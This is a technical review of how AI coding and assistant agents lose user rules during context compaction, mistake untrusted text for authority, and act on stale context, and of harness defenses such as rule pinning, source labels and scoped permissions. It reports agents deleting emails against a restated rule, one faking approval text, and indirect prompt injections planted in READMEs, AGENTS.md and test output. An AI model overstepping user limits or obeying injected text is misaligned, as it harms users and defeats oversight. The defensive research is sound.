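A rival explanation for broken rules is that models attend less to early instructions as the context grows, even without compaction. Chen cites a study by Gamage that attributes declining compliance with prohibitions to this effect. Chen's evidence against this explanation is limited. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in an uncompacted context, but that context was only 5,900 tokens long.

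Wang and colleagues provide a better comparison at about 100,000 tokens. In one test, gpt-oss-120b could answer freely or call tools, and another model judged whether it complied with the constraint. It did so in the following percentages of clear cases:

- **No constraint in the history:** 28 percent.
- **Constraint at the start of the full history:** 73 percent.
- **Same history after compaction:** 32 percent.
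- **Constraint added after the summary, just before the request:** 99.7 percent.

Compaction lowered compliance by about 42 percentage points compared with the full history. The length of the full history and the constraint's distance from the request had already lowered compliance by 26 points compared with placing the constraint right before the request.

For weaker models, the long context was a bigger problem than losing the constraint in compaction, so avoiding compaction would not have protected their users. In a multiple-choice version of the test, a constraint at the start of the full history raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's compliance only from 44.5 to 45.7 percent, and Gemma-4-E4B's from 37.9 to 39.3 percent. Both complied more often when given a summary instead (59.8 and 45.8 percent), even though most of the summaries had lost the constraint.

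The two explanations also overlap, because the summarizer is itself a model reading a long context. In the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew. Shortening the history from 100,000 to 50,000 tokens raised gpt-oss-120b's retention by 23 points for constraints from the first message, but by only one point for constraints from the last. The summarization request comes at the end, so the shorter history brought the early constraints much closer to it. Weak attention may therefore be one reason the rule is missing from the summary.

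A missing rule also doesn't always lead to a violation. In ProgramBench runs with no violations before the first compaction, agents later broke a rule in 0.6 percent of cases where a summary had dropped it and 0.3 percent of cases where a summary had kept it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 12 Opus runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction, typically within the first 30 of about 1,400 steps. This seems to conflict with Chen's result, but Chen asked for the forbidden action right after compaction. In real sessions, a dropped rule may never matter again, as was the case for half of the constraints dropped in SWE-chat.

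### Preserving rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask for a better summary. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to Anthropic's prompt that told the model to preserve every constraint that should govern future responses. In the chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3, but most constraints were still lost.

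Pinning avoids the summarizer. In Chen's version, Constraint Pinning, the harness keeps the rules in a separate store and puts them back word for word after each compaction. The rules in his tests took up about 47 tokens. With them pinned, none of the seven models broke a rule in the main test. The agents also completed 99 percent of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, so the pinned rules did not make them refuse legitimate requests. Chen also found that an attacker who controls text the agent reads can make a summary more likely to omit a rule. Pinning prevented violations in his basic tests of this attack, but it sometimes failed against a forged message claiming to revoke the rule.

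A harness can pin a rule only after identifying it. Wang and colleagues therefore use a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrives and add any lasting constraint to a list. The model also receives the preceding reply so that it can interpret phrases such as "do that going forward". After compaction, the harness appends the list to the summary.

The list contained 90 to 95 percent of the constraints, depending on the kind of history. Compliance rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. Reading the user messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

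The constraints in these tests began with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easier to recognize than a casual remark. The tests also did not measure how often the model turned a one-time request into a permanent rule. Rules are added to the list but never removed, so if the developer later allows schema changes, the old ban stays on the list and the agent has to work out from the conversation that the ban no longer applies. A harness for everyday use would also need a way to remove rules.

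Shah and Kathrotia propose a second safeguard, in which a model would compare the summary with the pinned constraints after compaction. If a constraint was missing, ordinary code would block or repair the summary. They note that nobody has yet measured what such a check costs or how many real omissions it catches.

Developers can get some of the benefit of pinning by writing a rule in an instruction file that the harness reloads from disk, as Claude Code does with the main CLAUDE.md. The closest controlled evidence is Chen's comparison of rules from different sources. Compaction added no violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message and by 45 when it was in a memory entry.

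An instruction file is less convenient for a rule that comes up during the work. In Claude Code, an edit to the main CLAUDE.md does not reach the model right away, so the developer should also type the new rule into the conversation. Someone then has to delete the rule from the file when it is no longer needed, or it will apply to every later session.

### Why restating a rule may not be enough

Even after the user restated the rule, the agent in the inbox experiment deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails. Wang and colleagues did not test why this happened.

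The summary may be part of the reason, because a reminder does not correct a summary that has turned the request for suggestions into a deletion task. The agent can then take "keep going" as permission to delete. It had received similar messages before compaction and had never deleted anything, so the wording of these messages alone does not explain the deletions. If this explanation is right, a harness should preserve the user's original request along with the rule, as Mistral Vibe does with earlier user messages.

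Session length may also matter. ConPact checks one response right after the constraint, but the inbox agent had to obey the rule through a long series of tool calls while the reminder moved further back in the context. A hypothetical agent that obeys a rule 99 percent of the time would break it at least once in about 13 percent of sessions with 14 independent decisions.

### Enforcing rules in code

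A rule enforced in code still applies when the model's context no longer contains it. If the deletion tool in the inbox experiment had required the user to click a button, the agent could not have deleted emails without approval, whatever the summary contained.

Few written rules have this kind of protection ready to use. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and found 870 security rules. About 4 to 16 percent had a matching built-in control in Claude Code, depending on how strictly a match was defined. For example, a permission rule can block the command in "Do not run rails credentials", but no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because that would require reading each commit's contents. The search missed about a third of the security rules, so the percentages describe only those it found.

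Yan did not count hooks, which run a developer's own checks before a tool call, so developers who write hooks can enforce more rules than these figures suggest. However, the file doesn't show which rules the harness enforces, so a developer may write "never" and assume that the harness will block the action.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a rules file alongside a gate, a program that blocked forbidden requests before they reached a web service. The agents' usual permission prompts were off. With the gate in place, agents attempted forbidden requests in five of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate blocked all 11 requests. In 45 other runs with neither the gate nor the rules file, forbidden requests reached the service in seven. The attempts were too rare to show whether the rules file made agents more careful, and because of an error in the test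 script, the web service tests never included the rules file without the gate. The study did not involve compaction, but this kind of gate would work the same way after compaction.

A developer could enforce the schema rule by blocking edits to migration files, the scripts that change a database's structure. The agent could still change the schema through a program it writes and runs, so giving it a database account without permission to alter tables would be more reliable. Process instructions are harder to enforce. A harness can require approval before a command runs, but it can't easily detect whether the agent has finished one phase of the work and should pause for review, so that kind of instruction still has to remain in the context.

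## Losing track of who said what

Pinning keeps the developer's rules in the context, but the context can also contain text that looks like permission nobody gave. Suppose the developer in the login fix has forbidden changes to the database schema, and the test output contains the line "schema change approved", left over from a colleague's old script. The model receives both as tokens in the same sequence. The agent has to follow the developer's rule, while the line is at most evidence that someone once approved some change. A model that loses track of where each came from can mistake the line for the developer's permission to change the schema.

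Qu and colleagues use "instruction integrity" to mean that every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user. Users can delegate their authority. If a user writes "follow the setup steps in the README", those steps gain authority, but only for the setup.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this confusion by placing text in material that an agent will read, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. The attack is indirect because the text arrives through a file, web page or tool result, not through the user's message. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) trust only the developer's request, the system prompt and the developer's private settings. They class file contents and command output as untrusted. They also distrust AGENTS.md because any contributor to the repository can change it. Most harnesses load that file as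 standing guidance, so an agent has to follow its conventions without letting it grant permissions. Providers train models to be skeptical of untrusted instructions, but the models can still misjudge a passage.

### How a claim gains authority in memory

While the original message is in the context, its role gives some indication of its source. This can be lost when a model summarizes the message or merges it into persistent memory. For example, a memory system may store "The user lives in Seattle" whether the user said so or the agent read it in someone else's report. The claim could be true in both cases, but the agent is entitled to update the user's profile only if the user made the claim.

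Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this loss authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They wrote seven pairs of histories from each of 50 customer-service conversations, 350 pairs in all. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task, which the agent could complete only by recalling the claim. In one history, the user stated the claim. In the other, it came from a source that could not authorize the task, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopted it.

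The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim came out of memory with more authority than its source had. The exception, a version of the memory system Mem0 running on GPT-5.5, dropped all 350 claims that lacked authority.

The figure of 48 counts combinations with any such error, so it doesn't show how common the errors were. On average, the systems dropped 74.0 percent of the unauthorized claims, gave 17.8 percent too much authority and kept 8.2 percent with the source intact. About two thirds of the claims they kept had gained authority. Dropping claims also hid part of the problem. With one set of instructions, the error rate rose from 21.6 to 55.8 percent when the researchers made the models keep the claim. It fell to 9.9 percent when the prompt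 also asked for the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim.

Another test gave models a ready-made memory and the later task. The table shows how often they took the action with and without the user's authorization.

| What the model received | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
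| Claim with its source described in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Given only the claim, the models could not tell the two cases apart. The warning made them act less often in both cases. Describing the source in words helped a little, but a separate label helped far more.

Zhan and colleagues propose storing such a label with every memory. A model picks the message that best supports the memory, and ordinary code then labels the memory "authorized" if that message came from the user, "attested" if it came from the assistant and "unendorsed" if it came from a tool. In an end-to-end test of 350 cases, labels reduced unauthorized actions from 59 (16.9 percent) to 0, while completed authorized tasks went from 139 to 140. On the 70 pairs not used to choose the models, unauthorized actions fell from 10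 to 0, though zero in 70 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent.

The agent completed only 40 percent of the authorized tasks, partly because labels cannot restore information that was dropped from memory. Converting roles to labels would also need more care in a coding agent, because Codex and Claude Code put project instructions into messages with the user role. This rule would therefore label instructions written by a colleague as the developer's own.

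Harnesses also need to preserve each message's role until the summary is written. Dabirsiaghi (2026) found in *Compaction Laundering* that harnesses that keep the role as a separate field avoided a misattribution that occurred in harnesses that flatten the history to text.

### Source labels that follow the text

Information-flow control, a computer security method decades older than language models, attaches a label to each piece of data and computes a label for everything derived from it. The simplest version has two labels, trusted and untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the default rule that new text takes the combined label of all its inputs. With two labels, a summary is untrusted if any message it covers is untrusted.

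Rewriting text cannot make it more trusted. In an example from *SPA* (2026), the summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies the same principle to privacy, so a summary of two records may leave the system only if both records are allowed to.

Suppose compaction has turned the leftover line in the test output into an entry under "Decisions" in the summary. The model then proposes a tool call that writes to `db/schema.sql`, with a field named `approval_state` set to "approved". The harness had labeled the test output untrusted when it arrived. The summary inherits this label, and so does the call. If the harness's policy permits schema changes only on trusted authority, the harness blocks the call.

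The harness itself has to attach the label when the tool returns, because the output may misstate its own origin. Shah and Kathrotia built a harness layer that records labels and sources at every transfer. They tested it on 240 controlled runs, half of them with a planted fault such as authority collapse or a dropped constraint. The full records exposed 98.3 percent of the faults with no false alarms, compared with 16.7 percent for a log of tool calls alone. Removing the links between passages and their sources reduced the share of faults that could be traced to the right step from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. The checks that needed no model took a median of less than a tenth of a millisecond. Because the researchers designed both the faults and the checks, detection would probably be worse in live use.

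A single label for a whole call is coarse, because an agent can reasonably take a file path from a test log but should not take an approval from one.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

Santos-Grueiro's Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) checks the parts of a tool call separately, just before the harness executes it. A written policy classifies every field of every kind of call. It protects fields that select or authorize an effect, such as the tool, the path and the approval. Untrusted text can supply a value for a protected field only through a "typed release", in which trusted code validates one narrow value and permits it in one named field.

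In the call to write `db/schema.sql`, the path may come from the test output. Trusted code can check that it names a file in the permitted part of the repository and then release it for the path field. The value "approved" also comes from the test output, through the summary, but only a reference to a recorded approval may fill that field. No such approval exists, so CXI rejects the call even if the path passes its check. The agent may still quote the log line in a comment, because text in a comment doesn't authorize anything.

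If the developer had approved the change, the harness would still have to work out exactly how the call would alter the repository, and a validator would have to accept that alteration. The harness would then use up a permission valid only for this call, so that nothing in the log could cause the agent to repeat the call.

CXI tracks what influenced a value as well as where its characters came from. If a log entry leads the model to pick a tool from the harness's own list, the tool's name is genuine, but CXI still treats the choice as untrusted. Such influence is hard to trace because a model normally writes a tool call from its whole context. With open-weight models, CXI generates each protected field from a separate prompt that contains only trusted text and released values. With hosted models, the model reads the untrusted material and extracts facts in one request, and the protected fields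 come from trusted policy or from a separate request that doesn't include the raw text. Such requests took about 9 to 15 seconds in the tests.

In 192 test cases, checking only the format of a call let every unauthorized action through, while CXI blocked them all. In a separate test with 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro again observed no unauthorized action. The agents completed 231 of the tasks (58 percent). In 73 of the other episodes the harness could not parse the model's output, in 61 the proposed change was not authorized, and in 35 an authorized change did not solve the task. The 61 refusals (15 percent of all episodes) are the closest measure of how much work the checks prevented, although some may have been correct.

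The absence of unauthorized actions shows that ordinary code enforced the policy successfully. It does not rule out mistakes in the policy, because the policy itself defines what is unauthorized. Writing the policy takes considerable work. The one in the tests covered 149 fields in 24 kinds of action, and an audit of its first version found 18 problems, including fields that accepted an approval written in ordinary language.

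### Permissions stored outside the conversation

CapScope, the harness mechanism that Bouras and colleagues built for Pi, restricts agents' actions without having to identify who suggested them. It gives each agent its own permissions, within an upper limit that it sets before any agent reads the project, and stores those permissions outside the context.

For the login fix, a separate model call would receive only the developer's request and the names of the project's files. It might predict that the task requires reading the project, writing in `src/` and running the tests. Ordinary code checks this prediction and sets it as the upper limit on permissions for the task. The main agent then delegates the work to subagents. The one that runs the tests gets permission to read files and run tests, and the one that writes the fix gets permission to write in `src/`.

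When either subagent proposes the write to `db/schema.sql`, the harness blocks it because neither has permission for that file. The false approval in the summary doesn't change this, since permissions are stored elsewhere and compaction can't alter them. But if the first prediction had been so broad that it included `db/`, text in the project could have led the main agent to pass permission for that directory to the subagent that writes the fix, and the harness would have allowed that subagent's write.

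Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs. In each run, they placed an instruction that was unrelated to the repair in one of five places: a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill, a source comment or the test output. They ran each combination three times under each of four sets of permissions, for a total of 300 runs, 75 for each row of the table.

| Permissions | Unrelated instruction carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
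|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The forbidden list hardly helped, because the unrelated actions were ordinary ones for a software project. A shared policy has to allow every agent to do whatever any of them needs, so the agent that reads the test output can also edit the source. CapScope completed as many repairs as the shared policy and blocked most of the actions that the shared policy allowed. The check provided the protection, since the model still proposed the unrelated action in 34 of CapScope's 75 runs. All three protection failures came through AGENTS.md.

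The main drawback was longer run times. The mean was more than twice as long as with no restrictions, partly because agents kept repeating blocked calls and partly because five runs reached the 900-second limit. The median was 208 seconds. Two of the seven incomplete repairs failed because the first prediction had left out a permission that the fix required. In two others, the subagent that ran the tests proposed the right edit but was not allowed to make it, and the edit never reached the subagent that could. The remaining three had passing tests but ran out of time.

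These were small repairs with a single model, qwen3.5-flash, and permissions are harder to predict for a long task with changing requirements. CapScope also can't prevent misuse of a permission it has granted. For example, an agent allowed to run the tests can execute whatever code they load, so it still needs a sandbox.

### When distrust spreads

In the login fix, source labels cause problems for the agent almost immediately. The first tool call, which reads `auth.ts`, follows from the developer's request. Every later request to the model contains at least one file from the repository. If those files are untrusted, the default rule makes the other seven tool calls untrusted, including both edits. If the project's instruction file is also untrusted, all eight calls are untrusted.

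Compaction doesn't reset a run's label, because the summary inherits the labels of the files it replaces. *APPA* (2026) describes the same pattern in its own system, where new data can make a run's label more restrictive but never less. Security researchers call this label creep.

Zhan and colleagues tested giving every memory the label of the least trusted source in its history. This reduced the share of actions the models carried out from about half to 5.1 percent, for both authorized and unauthorized actions. Almost all of the remaining actions came from GPT-5.4 mini, which often acted despite the label. The other six models carried out at most 0.6 percent of either kind, which made them safe but of little use for these tasks. To carry out only authorized actions, an agent needs labels that correctly distinguish between claims.

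A better arrangement of agents and tools can slow the spread. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found in a simulator that some features of the arrangement correlated strongly with lost usefulness (rank correlation of up to 0.96). It concludes that design alone can't prevent the loss, so a system also needs declassification, a controlled way to relax a label.

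Shah and Kathrotia list four ways to keep one untrusted message from tainting the whole summary during compaction. The simplest is to summarize trusted and untrusted messages separately. This would keep the developer's rule about the schema apart from the colleague's line, but it requires a second summary. The next request still contains both summaries, so the default rule makes the model's next call untrusted. Separate summaries preserve the record of who said what, but another mechanism has to use that record when it checks an action.

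Labeling each claim is more precise. In the memory experiment, the predicted labels matched the reference labels for 98.7 percent of 4,453 memories and gave too much authority to 0.6 percent, or about 27 memories. The memories were short statements, usually with one main source. A finding such as "the server invalidates the old credential too early" is harder to label because it rests on several files and the model's own reasoning. The labeling model also reads the untrusted text, which could influence the labels it assigns.

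Masking old tool outputs avoids rewriting them, so each remaining message keeps its own label. In experiments on coding tasks, masking also had little effect on task success for most models. But the model's explanation of a bug stays in the context after the harness masks the files it was based on, and strictly speaking, that explanation is also untrusted.

The harness can also store untrusted output in a variable that the planning model can pass on but not read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* explains that a second model without tools processes the contents, so the planning model's context stays trusted. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a subagent use tools and hides its result from the main agent. The main agent can read the result only if everything it does next carries a lower trust label. Both arrangements suit work that the agent can plan in advance.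 In debugging, the next step usually depends on the last test result, so the main agent would have to read most of the results.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the rest. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0 percent of the unnecessary labels this way, but it missed a real influence in 3.9 percent of episodes, and a missed influence could be the one that mattered. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels that record how much of an output derives from each source. But a small contribution can be decisive, like the single word "approved" in the schema example.

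The harness can instead ask the developer to authorize a call. If it asked about every untrusted call in the login fix, the developer would face seven questions during a small repair and might soon approve them without reading. If it asked only about the schema change, the developer would have good reason to consider the question. This is a reason to require trusted authority for a few consequential actions, such as changing the schema or publishing code, and to use permissions like CapScope's for ordinary edits. Someone still has to decide which actions are consequential, and the agent could make a harmful edit within its permissions.

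All of these defenses control the model's actions but not its beliefs. Qu and colleagues point out that checks on tool calls do not protect an agent's judgment from misleading data. If the test log wrongly blames `tokens.ts` for the login failure, the agent can edit the wrong file with permission, even if every label in its context is correct.

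## Errors and outdated information that stay in the window

A statement in the context can be wrong even when its source is labeled correctly. The model can write a false claim into its own context, or a true claim can become outdated soon after the harness loads it. Because the harness resends the text with every request, a single error can affect many later steps, even if nobody is attacking the agent.

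### Mistakes the model rereads as facts

Suppose that during the login fix, the model explains the bug and wrongly states that `tokens.ts` is a generated file that nobody should edit by hand. No file or tool result supports this. When the developer later asks for a change that belongs in `tokens.ts`, the model puts a workaround in `auth.ts` instead. If a summary or a note for future sessions repeats the claim, the claim will outlast the conversation.

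In an early example from 2025, an independent developer had Gemini play the video game Pokémon Blue. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, describes a harness that summarized the agent's actions every 100 turns, condensed the summaries every 1,000 turns and kept a list of goals. The model several times concluded that it needed an item called TEA, which exists only in later remakes of the game, and spent many hours looking for it. In an article for O'Reilly, Drew Breunig quotes the report's term for such cases, "context poisoning", and its remark that false goals and summaries often took a very long time to undo. Compaction did not remove the errors, because the harness carried the goals and summaries forward. A second Gemini instance reviewed the play every 25 turns, but it read the same context and could miss the error, much as Gemini CLI's check of its own summaries could.

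*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested whether mistakes lead to more mistakes. Models looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running total. The experiment varied the share of wrong answers in the history and always measured accuracy at turn 100, to keep the number of turns constant. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Larger models coped better with long contexts but were no less prone to self-conditioning. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which reviews this work, the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering. This is encouraging for coding agents, which often run on reasoning models, but reasoning alone can't correct every kind of error. A model can redo a sum that way, but it has to open a file to find out whether `tokens.ts` is generated.

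Some newer models are still vulnerable to earlier mistakes in their context. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without such mistakes. If models stuck to answers they were sure of, their success rates would rank the problems similarly in both conditions. On spatial reasoning problems, the rank correlation between the two success rates was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1. This suggests that initial confidence protected GPT-4.1 very little, though the correlations do not measure how far accuracy fell.

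### Files that change after the model reads them

After the model edits `auth.ts`, the old version is still in its context, and the model may copy lines from it into its next edit. That edit may then fail because the editing tool can't find those lines in the file. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure on a real issue in a Hugging Face library. The model can see from the error message that something is wrong. But if the developer shortens the credential's lifetime by hand and then asks how long a login lasts, the model may give the old figure without any error.

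Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested this silent kind of failure with 40 general-knowledge questions. They altered a fact in the documents, let the agent read it, and then restored the original. The agent could search and read files but not run commands. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

| What the harness did after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all models |
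|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 | 1.56 million |
| Added an alert naming the file | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| Required the model to view the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Corrected or removed the old text (Concord) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |
| Comparison: the file never changed | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.92 million |

The alert helped mainly when the model reread the file. In the GLM runs, the model was right in 17 of 18 cases when it reread the file after an alert, and in 6 of 22 otherwise. Claude Code's note about changed files works similarly, so a harness that sends such notes should probably also require a reread before the model relies on the file.

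Concord, the researchers' own system, stores a hash of each file the model reads. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it almost certainly changes when they do. When an edit produces a new hash, Concord finds the old text in the context. It corrects small differences in place, and for larger ones it removes the text and tells the model to reread the file.

The perfect score is weak evidence about everyday coding, because in every task an outdated fact determined the answer and the agent had no tests that could reveal the error. The prototype detects only changes made through its own editing tool, so it would miss the developer's manual edit. It also does not revise the model's conclusions, so in the login fix it would update the text of `auth.ts` but not the model's 800-token explanation of the old version. Finally, correcting early text invalidates the prompt cache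 from that point on, and the token counts do not include the extra processing this requires.

CORVUS avoids outdated copies of files altogether. The model registers a file, and the harness puts the current contents of all registered files at the end of each request. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this reduced the average number of steps on SWE-PolyBench Verified from 45 to 28 and the cost per task from $5.27 to $2.62. Across four models, the share of tasks solved changed by −1.2 to +1.4 percentage points. Outdated copies therefore seem to have wasted effort more than they caused failure, at least on tasks where nobody else edits the files.

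The dollar figures match billing every input token at full price, so caching would probably reduce the saving. The file contents come after a history that grows at each step, so the provider has to process them again every time. On Claude Opus 5.5, sending the login fix's four source files this way in 100 requests would cost $2.76, compared with $0.14 if they stayed in the cache.

Some harnesses reject an edit if the file has changed since the model last read it. The one in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) checks this by recording the time of each read, and it tells the model to reread the file when it rejects an edit. This keeps the agent from overwriting a developer's changes, but the model can still answer a question with old information.

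Timestamps and version numbers can also change when the contents stay the same. In a run that *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) examined, rereading an unchanged file increased its version number, and the harness marked five tool outputs as outdated. The hashes were identical, so comparing them would have prevented the false alarm.

### Memories and instructions that no longer apply

Suppose the login fix keeps the old credential valid for another minute, and the model saves a note about it. A month later, the team reverses the decision for security reasons. If the harness only adds notes, the outdated note can still appear in the model's context in later sessions.

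Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEPA* that a memory that keeps everything can be worse than no memory. In their main test, an agent had to pick the right tool for each task, and the right choice later changed without notice. After the change, the agent succeeded in 21.0 percent of tasks with a memory that kept everything, 30.9 percent with no memory, and 95.0 percent with TEPA, which revokes contradicted entries.

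TEPA gives each memory a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the claim. Two memories conflict if they have the same key but different values. TEPA counts the outcomes that support a memory (*s*) and those that contradict it (*f*), and estimates its reliability as

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

TEPA revokes a memory if its estimated success rate falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes. One supporting outcome and four contradicting ones give an estimate of 2/7, or about 0.29, so the memory is revoked. A memory with ten supporting outcomes would need 25 contradicting ones to fall below 0.3, so TEPA also revokes memories whose recent success rate is too low. Revoked memories stay in an archive for later review but no longer reach the model.

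The main test used scripted agents and supplied the keys, so it shows that the rule works but not how well a language model would apply it. A coding agent would first have to recognize that "old credentials stay valid for a minute" and "refreshing ends the old login at once" concern the same subject. In a test where a language model answered questions about facts stated outright, TEPA and simply overwriting the old value both scored 89.0 percent. For user preferences that changed, a version of TEPA that also tested new memories did no better overall than having no memory.

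Instruction files can also become outdated. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes projects whose instruction file asks for `print` while every existing module uses `logging`. The agents usually followed the file, which the paper attributes to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code only as tool output. Across 40 projects and two agents, adding one sentence led the agents to follow the code in nine out of ten choices. Following the code could be a mistake when a team has just adopted a new convention that the file reflects and the code does not.

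An outdated line does no harm if the task never leads the agent to what the line describes. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), one line named the wrong folder for certain files. When a vague bug report pointed to those files, Claude Haiku used the wrong folder in 20 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet in 19. A precise request can offer some protection. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku used the wrong folder in 4 runs and Sonnet in 12.

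### Incomplete rollback

If the developer rejects the login fix and restores only the files, the model may write a regression test for an edit that no longer exists. If the developer rewinds only the conversation, `auth.ts` still contains an edit that is no longer in the model's context. Even if the developer rewinds both, a note saved during the abandoned work can reappear in the next session.

The inference server may also keep cached computation from the abandoned work. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested whether this cache can change a model's decisions. Each model had to send a document to an approved recipient after the application had discarded text naming a different one. The model received the same final message twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the remaining conversation, so only the cache could have caused a difference in the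 result. The old cache changed this protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Two of the seven models sent the document to the wrong recipient in all nine of their cases, and three never did.

The discarded text came from a simulated attacker, so the study does not measure how often an ordinary abandoned edit causes harm. But even text that only stated a recipient changed the decision in 7 of 21 cases, compared with 10 of 21 for an explicit order. An abandoned plan to lengthen login sessions could conceivably influence later work in the same way.

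LangGraph, a framework for building agents, correctly restored its own record of the conversation, but computation left in the cache from the discarded text still changed the decision in 25 of 45 cases. Telling the model to distrust rejected content reduced this to 14 of 45. Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the point before the discarded text, and restoring a saved copy each prevented every failure in the cases tested. Ordinary prompt caches, such as the one in the server software vLLM, are not affected, but Zhang and Yang did not test the internal caches of commercial providers.

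A safe rollback therefore needs a single restore point that covers the files, the conversation, the memory notes and the server's session. Even such a rollback cannot unsend a message the agent has already sent.

### Whether to keep failed attempts

Suppose the agent first tries to fix the login bug by extending a time limit, and the test still returns a 401. Deleting this attempt from the context could keep it from misleading the model, but the model might then try the same fix again.

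The studies of earlier mistakes support deleting them, as does an experiment by Microsoft and Salesforce that Breunig describes. Splitting the information in a prompt across several messages lowered scores by an average of 39 percent, and OpenAI's o3 dropped from 98.1 to 64.1. The researchers found that models answered before they had all the information and then relied too heavily on those early answers.

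Some evidence also supports keeping a record of failures. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which agents that retried blindly repeated the same underlying errors. They describe AgentRewind, which returns an agent to an earlier checkpoint but lets it keep information from the failed attempt.

The findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of failure. In the experiments with running totals and split prompts, the model received no signal that its earlier answers were wrong, whereas a coding agent's failed fix usually comes with a failing test. This difference suggests deleting the full attempt but keeping a line such as "Extended the time limit in `auth.ts`; the refresh test still returned a 401." The line should record what happened and leave out guesses about the cause, since "time limits are not the problem" could itself be an error that stays in the context. None of these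 studies compared keeping, deleting and shortening failed attempts on coding tasks, so this is a reasonable compromise that still needs testing.

When errors have spread through the context, starting over may be easier than correcting them one by one. The model writes a plan with the goal, the developer's constraints, the state of the work and the remaining steps. The harness then starts a new context with just the plan, and the model rereads the files it needs. The split-prompt experiment gives some indirect support for this, since models did much better when they received the same information all at once.

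A plan can also copy errors, as the Pokémon agent's list of goals did, so someone should check it against the files before it is used, such as the developer or a subagent that has not seen the old conversation. It helps if the plan gives a source for each claim, because unsupported claims, such as the one that `tokens.ts` is generated, are then easier to notice.

### Tracing an error to its entry point

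If the developer finds the false claim about `tokens.ts` in a saved note, deleting the note may not be enough, because the summary could contain the claim too. The developer needs to know where the claim first appeared and what copied it, which is difficult to determine from ordinary logs. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, on which the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2 percent of cases.

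A November 2026 proposal would have the harness write an audit record whenever it moves information between stores. The record identifies the input and output text with hashes and source labels. It also lists who acted, with what permission, and which checks the harness ran. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so later tampering is detectable, and the agent cannot write to the log. Ordinary code can do most of the checking.

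| Transfer | What ordinary code can check | What needs a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading tool output | Source labels | – |
| Loading instructions and memories | File hashes, loading rules | – |
| Compaction | Whether identifiers survived | Whether each constraint survived in other words |
| Writing a memory | Its source, and its truth if a test exists | How much authority the source had |
| Merging memories | Sources, revoked entries | How much authority the source had |
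| Taking an action | Permissions, source labels | Likely effects, predicted in advance |
| Rollback | Whether the restored states belong together | – |
| Delegating to a subagent | Whether its permissions stay within the main agent's | – |

The developer could use the records to trace the false claim from the note to the summary to the model's explanation. The session history would show that no tool result supported the claim. But the records cannot prove that the claim is false, and the proposal includes no method for checking whether a memory is true when no test exists.

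Shah and Kathrotia planted 120 faults, 20 of each of six kinds, in a test of 240 runs. The full set of checks missed two, and the checks that need no model missed ten, all of them constraints lost through paraphrasing. OpenTelemetry, a standard tracing format, revealed only 23.3 percent of the faults and raised false alarms in 35 percent of the normal runs. The new records took up only about half a megabyte per thousand transfers.

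OpenTelemetry did poorly partly because the people who proposed the new records chose the faults, and it has no fields for some of the information those faults involve. The new records produced no false alarms in 120 normal runs, but the true rate could still be up to about 3 percent.

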